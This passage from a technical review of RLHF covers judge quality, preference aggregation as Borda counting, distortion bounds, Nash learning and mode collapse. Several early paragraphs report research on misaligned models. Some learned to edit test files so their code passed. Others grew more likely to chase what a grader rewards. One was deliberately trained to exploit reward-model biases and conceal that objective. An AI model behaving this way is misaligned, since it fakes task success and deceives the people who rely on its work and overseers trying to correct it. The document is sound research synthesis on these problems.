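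The effect may be weaker in offline RLHF. A coding task often includes clear clues about how it will be graded, such as a file of tests, whereas a chat prompt usually contains no information about the reward model. Developers also tend to keep preference training short to avoid overoptimisation, and the o3 gap grew with more training. However, a single frozen reward model scores every prompt, so anything the policy learns about what that model rewards is useful on all of them.

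The o3 result may not hold even for other models trained on checkable rewards. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after such training. The repeat test was one person's project during a course. Højmark and colleagues warn that a negative result is hard to interpret, because they had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably.

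Theoretical work may help explain why models differ. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

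Varied training tasks could favor reward-seeking over tricks that work on only one kind of task. Suppose training makes 1,000 updates. Such a trick gets about 100 of them if there are 10 kinds of task, but only about 10 if there are 100. A model that works out what the grader will reward can have that strategy reinforced by all 1,000 updates in both cases. The argument applies to reinforcement learning in general, so it could cover a preference reward model used on many kinds of prompt. It doesn't establish that RLHF in practice is varied or long enough for reward-seeking to be reinforced more than narrower tricks.

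In the work most closely related to preference rewards, Anthropic deliberately trained a model to exploit systematic biases in RLHF reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then tried to uncover the model's hidden objective. Anthropic later reproduced the model with Llama 3.3 70B and released it for other researchers. This work shows that a policy can learn such an objective, but not that ordinary RLHF would produce it.

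### Can the judgements be improved?

The most direct way to reduce mistaken judgements is to choose judges more carefully and give them clearer instructions and more time. Stiennon and colleagues succeeded with summaries after supervising labellers more closely, but they also used larger models than earlier projects, so it is unclear how much the supervision contributed. The GPT-4o case gives some support for using expert judges, since a few testers noticed a problem that ordinary users' ratings had not revealed. But other testers were more concerned with tone and style, and nobody had asked the testers to look for sycophancy. Training also can't help judges who lack the knowledge to check an answer, however careful they are.

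AI can do some of the judging at a scale that would be expensive with people. For R1's helpfulness reward, DeepSeek had another model judge the comparisons and controlled for two known biases, order and length. Those controls don't address unknown biases. An AI judge may also have learned from human preferences, and Sharma and colleagues found that reward models, like people, sometimes prefer sycophantic answers. Lai and colleagues found that many correct AI verdicts rest on poor reasons, which suggests that agreement with human choices isn't enough to show that a model is a good judge.

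Written criteria make explicit what judges, or a generative reward model, should look for, but developers still have to enforce them. OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update. OpenAI concluded that it also needed strong tests of whether models met its stated goals. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat it as a reason to block a release.

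Developers can also build training around the qualities they want. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) tried to reproduce an OpenAI study that used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to encourage traits such as truthfulness. After 100 steps of GRPO, a 20-billion-parameter open model improved on scenarios from new domains and on separate alignment tests. Other models improved much less, which Samyani and Jozdien attribute to the quality of their synthetic data and to newer models having less room to improve. Someone still has to decide which traits count as beneficial and how to recognise them in a response.

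Checkable rewards do not require a person to judge each response. The accurate reward in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* made answers more correct but left their explanations unconvincing. No such check exists for tact or good advice, and checks can have loopholes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* placed models in four games with deliberate flaws, such as a misleading measure of success or a reward the model could tamper with, and the models often learned to exploit them.

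Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained two models on coding tasks, rewarding them for passing tests, and both learned to edit the test files instead of solving the problems. Højmark and colleagues then measured how far each model's choice between two coding styles followed the grader's supposed preference. The average gap rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for a version of gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for a version of Kimi K2.5. Replacing human judges with an automatic check removed these models' incentive to flatter people but made them more likely to do what the grader rewards.

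## What does maximising an average leave out?

RLHF can serve people badly even when every judge knows what they want and chooses carefully. Its objective averages reward over prompts and responses, not over people. Before fine-tuning starts, a single reward model has merged everyone's choices into one score.

Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, and people value them on a scale from 0 to 1:

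| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of people | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 40% of people | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.36 | 0.70 |

On average, people value B almost twice as highly as A. Suppose each person chooses A over B with probability σ(k × (value of A − value of B)). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a temperature k, where a higher k means more consistent choices. At k = 20, the majority picks A with probability σ(2), or 88%, and the minority almost never picks it. A therefore wins 0.6 × 0.88, or about 53%, of all comparisons.

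A reward model fitted to these comparisons scores A 0.114 higher than B. If the reference policy gives each response half the time, the optimal policy at β = 0.02 gives A 99.7% of the time. This policy maximises the fine-tuning objective, but the average value falls from 0.53 to 0.36.

The example works only when k is above about 16. Below that, the majority's choices are random enough for B to win. The average outcome therefore gets worse when the majority chooses more consistently, because a mild preference then counts almost as much as a strong one.

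*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes how this could happen. A company trains a chatbot to advise on college admissions, using feedback from mostly well-off customers. Most of them would rather not read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This helps the majority slightly and harms the students who needed the information.

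### Pooled comparisons amount to Borda counting

The Borda count is a voting rule that ranks candidates by their average win rate against all the others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks responses in the same order as the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs and a reward model that can give each response any score.

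The reason lies in the slope of the Bradley-Terry loss. At the best fit, changing one response's score cannot lower the loss, so the wins the model predicts for that response must equal its actual wins:

Σ σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = Σ P(y beats y′), summed over all responses y′

The left side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. This also explains Xing's earlier example, where the fit ranked B above A although A beat both B and C. A won 60% of its comparisons, while B lost narrowly to A but beat C so often that it won 64% overall.

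If people always choose the response they value more, the Borda count replaces each person's value for a response with its percentile in that person's ranking of all the responses. Someone who needs a response desperately then counts about as much as someone who likes it a little better than the rest. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this can be a safeguard, because giving full weight to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

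Borda counting also rewards strategic answers. A labeller whose favourite is A can help it by voting against its closest rival in every comparison, even when they prefer the rival to the other option.

When disagreement behaves like random noise that affects every response in the same way, a reward model trained on pooled comparisons usually still ranks responses by their average value. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover that ranking from pooled comparisons, however many there are.

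### How much can pooling cost?

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss as the highest average value any permitted policy could reach, divided by the average value of the policy the method produces. In the example with A and B, this ratio is 0.70/0.36, or about 1.9. A method's distortion is the largest value this ratio can take for any population.

Their analysis assumes that everyone's values lie between 0 and 1 and can be compared across people, and that everyone chooses by the Bradley-Terry formula with the same k. It also assumes that there is one prompt with a finite set of responses, that the policy can give those responses any probabilities, and that the number of comparisons grows without limit.

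Some loss is unavoidable even then. Let k = 20, and suppose 9% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining 91% value A at 0 and every other response at 0.01. A's average value is 0.09, ten times that of any other response. The minority's preference is 100 times as strong as the majority's, but its choices are only ten times as far from an even split. Because the majority is ten times as large, the two effects cancel, and every pair of responses splits the vote 50–50. If each person makes one comparison, the data look like coin tosses and no method can find A.

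In general, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k/2) × (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is close to k/2 unless k is small. The results for particular methods are:

| Method | No limit on divergence | Policy held near a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About k/2 | About k/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about k, at most of order k² | Can grow exponentially with k |

Staying near a reference policy makes RLHF's worst case much worse. An example with k = 10, modelled on the proof by Gölz and colleagues, shows how. Nearly everybody values response C at 1, A at 0.1 and B at 0. Three people in 10,000 value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Judges have compared A and B with C 100,000 times as often as with each other.

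C wins almost every comparison. Because a few people love B, it beats C in 3.5 of 10,000 comparisons, while A beats C in only 2.7. The reward model therefore scores B above A, although A would win 73% of direct comparisons with B. This wouldn't matter with no limit on divergence, because the policy would choose C. But suppose the reference policy gives A and B half the time each and C almost never, and the policy may move at most 0.69 nats from it. The policy can then shift all its probability to B but cannot make C common. Always giving B is worth 0.0003 on average, while always giving A would be worth 0.1.

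This failure occurs only when the compared responses are very different from those the reference policy gives. A developer who downloads an old preference dataset could have such a mismatch, though it is unlikely to be this extreme. When the compared responses come from the reference policy, Gölz and colleagues know that RLHF's distortion can reach about k but leave the upper limit open.

The bounds also don't show how much is lost on typical data, because they describe populations constructed to defeat a method. Two methods with very different worst cases could do equally well on real preferences. The results also depend on k, which Gölz and colleagues suggest is about 4.6 if people choose something they value at 0 over something they value at 1 only 1% of the time. At that value, the unavoidable distortion is 2.34, and the reward model would correctly prefer B in the first example with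 A and B.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the reward model with a preference model. It takes two responses and predicts the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers one to the other. The goal is a policy that wins at least half the time against any other policy:

choose π to maximise the minimum, over all π′, of P(π beats π′)

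In game theory, such a policy is a Nash equilibrium. GRPO with groups of two has a similar reward term, although it usually compares the two responses by their reward model scores.

Nash learning differs most from RLHF when preferences form a cycle. Munos and colleagues consider three groups of people whose combined preferences form a cycle among three responses, with a majority of about two-thirds in each pair. If the groups are equal in size, the equilibrium gives each response a third of the time. A small change in group sizes changes these shares only slightly, whereas RLHF without a penalty would switch entirely to whichever response then scored highest.

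Nash learning still gives a clear majority what it prefers every time. In the first example, A wins 53% of comparisons with B, so the equilibrium without a penalty is to always give A, as RLHF would. Nash learning has the best possible guarantee for average value, but at k = 20 that guarantee allows a loss of up to a factor of 10, and the loss in this example is only a factor of 1.9.

It does avoid the exponential failure, because a preference model can learn that A beats B from a few direct comparisons, without having to fit the same scores to many comparisons with C. With a fixed dataset, however, those few comparisons may not be enough. In Gölz and colleagues' finite-data bound, the number of comparisons needed grows with the inverse square of the rarest response's frequency.

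Nash learning also makes training more complicated. For each prompt, Munos and colleagues generate a second response from an opponent, such as a mixture of the current and initial policies, and the preference model judges the pair. They tested the approach on summarising Reddit posts, using the language model PaLM 2 Large to compare its summaries with those from RLHF. A single AI judge's preferences can't show whether the policy serves a divided population better, so the case that it does is still mostly theoretical.

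### Recording who judged

When a dataset records who made each comparison, pooling the comparisons discards that information. In the example where every vote splits evenly, 9% of people would choose A every time they saw it, so several comparisons from each person would distinguish them from everyone else. The lower bound for all methods applies only when each person makes a single comparison.

Separate reward models would also solve the first example. The majority's model would score A higher by 2, and the minority's would score B higher by 20. Weighted by group size, B leads by 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 2 = 6.8. A gap of 20 is too large to measure accurately, since the minority would choose A about once in 485 million comparisons. But B leads whenever the minority's gap is above 3, which means choosing B more than 95% of the time, and a modest number of comparisons could establish that. The calculation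 assumes that both groups have the same k, because comparisons can't distinguish a group that chooses more carefully from one that cares more.

Gölz and colleagues cite several proposals that sort people into groups by their choices, fit a reward model to each group, and maximise the reward of the worst-off group. With the true values from the first example, such a method would give B 55% of the time and A 45%, so both groups would get a value of 0.55. The minority does much better than under RLHF, but the average value is 0.55, lower than the 0.70 from always giving B.

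Protecting the worst-off group also requires knowing which group is worst off, which can't be learned from comparisons because scores have no natural zero. Adding 0.5 to both of the minority's scores leaves its predicted choices unchanged but cuts B's share from 55% to 9%. The developer has to set each group's zero point some other way.

Other proposals estimate individual preferences and personalise the reward. All these methods divide the same comparisons among more models or parameters, which leaves even less data to fit each one. Personalisation also needs information about the user when the model responds. In offline RLHF, nobody can add the judges' identities later if the original project did not record them.

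Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model for datasets that don't identify the judges. It gives each response a range of possible values instead of a single score, and a wide range suggests that judges disagreed. The pessimistic score is the value at the bottom 1% of that range. They tested the model on Anthropic's dialogue data, where some judges had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The test included jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer.

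| Reward model | Trained on | Preferred the harmful answer to a jailbreak | Matched judges on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness choices | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness choices | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Range of values, average score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Range of values, pessimistic score | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Pessimism roughly halved the standard model's error rate on jailbreaks but lowered helpfulness by two points. These results are for reward models only, with no policy fine-tuning. The disagreement also came from two sets of instructions, which probably makes it easier to detect than disagreement that comes from differences in people's values.

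### Can the user ask for another view?

Defaulting to the majority's view matters less if users can easily ask for a different one. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training preserves a model's ability to switch views on request. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, where each answer reflects one side of a cultural difference, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained models to favour one side, then told them to answer from the other.

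The side the models were trained to take soon dominated their default answers, including on topics that were not in the training data. With more training, or a weaker penalty for diverging from the starting model, the models also became worse at following instructions to take the other side. This happened with supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLHF. Most failures occurred because the models could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view, and only a small share were refusals.

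Llama 3.1 had lost almost all ability to follow the opposing view, but a short round of training on identifying each side's answer restored it to over 90%, and the model mostly kept its trained default. Dierking and colleagues caution that the questions in this extra training resembled the test instructions, which may account for some of the recovery. They also deliberately used a one-sided training signal, whereas commercial models are trained on a mixture of goals.

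### Small reward gaps leave few responses

Fine-tuning can reduce variety even when everyone agrees. In the formula for the optimal policy, a reward gap of Δ between two responses multiplies their relative probability by exp(Δ/β). GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that at β = 0.001, a gap of 0.1 multiplies the better response's probability relative to the other by about 10^43. They use the term "mode collapse" for when a policy concentrates on one kind of good response and neglects the others.

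In this example, the reference policy gives ten stories equally often, and each scores 0.05 more than the one before. Judges would prefer the best story to the worst only 61% of the time. The effective number in the table is the number of equally likely stories that would have the same entropy, a standard measure of variety.

| β | Share of the best story | Effective number of stories |
|---|---|---|
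| Reference policy | 10% | 10 |
| 1 | 12% | 9.9 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 5.3 |
| 0.02 | 92% | 1.4 |
| 0.001 | Over 99.9% | 1.0 |

The collapse therefore follows from the objective itself, and a better optimiser would only reach it more exactly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* makes a similar argument about maximising average reward in general, and argues that weak regularisation and poor exploration do not fully explain the collapse.

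Equal rewards don't restore variety either, because the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's ratio between equally rewarded answers at every β. If the reference policy gives one answer 15 times as often as another, the rarer answer can become equally likely only if its reward is higher.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) shows that, under the same formula, when people split between two answers, the optimal policy weights each by its share of the votes raised to the power 1/β. If the reference policy gives both answers equal probability, a 60–40 split stays 60–40 at β = 1, and a lower β exaggerates it, as with the judges who preferred the agreeable reply. The penalty coefficient β therefore sets both the influence of the reference policy and the sharpness of the result. The paper proposes a method that separates these two effects and reports more varied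 output.

The penalty can still help preserve variety. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that variety kept declining in planning tasks without a penalty. With one, the policy kept some of the starting model's variety but became less accurate on the training tasks. This is consistent with the earlier finding, because a penalty can slow the loss of variety and still be far too weak to prevent it at the usual values of β.

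### How much variety do models lose?

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) found that RLHF reduced variety both among responses to one prompt and across different prompts. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared checkpoints of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 15 tasks to find which stage of training is responsible. For each prompt, they generated 16 responses and measured how much the responses differed in meaning. The table gives the changes as percentages of the base model's variety.

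| Version of Olmo 3 | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | | | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss came before reinforcement learning. The Think version learned from examples written by only two other models, which probably explains its sharp early drop. The early loss matters for RLHF because the supervised model is usually the reference policy, and the optimal policy can only reweight outputs the supervised model can already produce.

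These figures are limited evidence about reinforcement learning with a preference reward, because Olmo 3's last stage used automatic checks and no KL penalty. The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On grade-school maths, the last stage alone reduced the Instruct version's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's variety.

Karouzos and colleagues found that eliminating wrong answers accounted for 62% of the drop in variety on a programming test. On a test of following precise instructions, however, 83% of the drop remained when they counted only correct responses. Stories showed the clearest trade-off. The effective number of different stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, yet a language model judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Training therefore benefits a reader who sees one story but gives fewer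 distinct ideas to someone who asks for 16.

Word counts can miss this kind of loss. The Think version's stories used a much wider range of words and phrases than the base model's, but were more alike in meaning.

### Changing the target

Raising β preserves variety, but it also preserves bad responses. GX-Chen and colleagues instead change the rewards of responses that score above a chosen threshold. Their method, MARA, picks the good response z that the reference policy gives most often, and gives every good response y the reward

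r(z) + β log(π_ref(z) / π_ref(y))

The added term exactly offsets the reference policy's preference for z, so the optimal policy produces all the good responses equally often. In a test where a model had to output either 1 or 2, all but one of the ordinary training runs settled on a single number. Many of the runs with MARA produced both about equally often.

They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on chat prompts with a learned reward model. A separate reward model scored the results.

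| Method | Separate reward model's score | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning | Distinct kinds of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.41 | 0.220 | 4.0 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.50 | 0.193 | 4.0 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.51 | 0.192 | 3.9 |
| MARA with KL(π‖π_ref) | 1.45 | 0.54 | 0.186 | 4.1 |
| MARA with KL(π_ref‖π) | 1.60 | 0.57 | 0.193 | 4.6 |

MARA did better than GRPO and RLOO on most measures, but it didn't recover the variety of meaning lost in training. It also treats every response above the threshold as equally good, so training doesn't favour an excellent answer over an adequate one. If the reward model is unreliable, MARA would also raise the probability of rare responses that scored well by mistake.

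Another idea is to penalise a different divergence. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) studies this for tasks with checkable answers, where training often improves a model's first attempt but worsens its best of many attempts. GX-Chen and colleagues doubt that switching to KL(π_ref‖π) is enough alone. They show that the optimal policy under this penalty can also concentrate on one kind of response, and that the strength of the penalty and the differences in reward matter more.

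For contested questions, Dierking and colleagues propose setting the mix of views directly. The developer chooses a target distribution over views, and training adds a separately weighted penalty for departing from it. The optimal mix is a compromise between the target and what ordinary RLHF would produce. Suppose RLHF would express one view 99% of the time and the target is 60%. If the new penalty's weight equals β, that view appears 92% of the time, and if the weight is nine times β, it appears 70% of the time. The relative probabilities of responses that express the same view stay as they would be under ordinary RLHF.

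The method needs one language model to recognise which prompts call for several views and a second to place each response on a scale between them. In a preliminary test with two settings, it moved the mix on one cultural dimension closer to the target while training increased the reward on another. Somebody still has to choose the target, and a vote among labellers would bring back the problem of combining their preferences.
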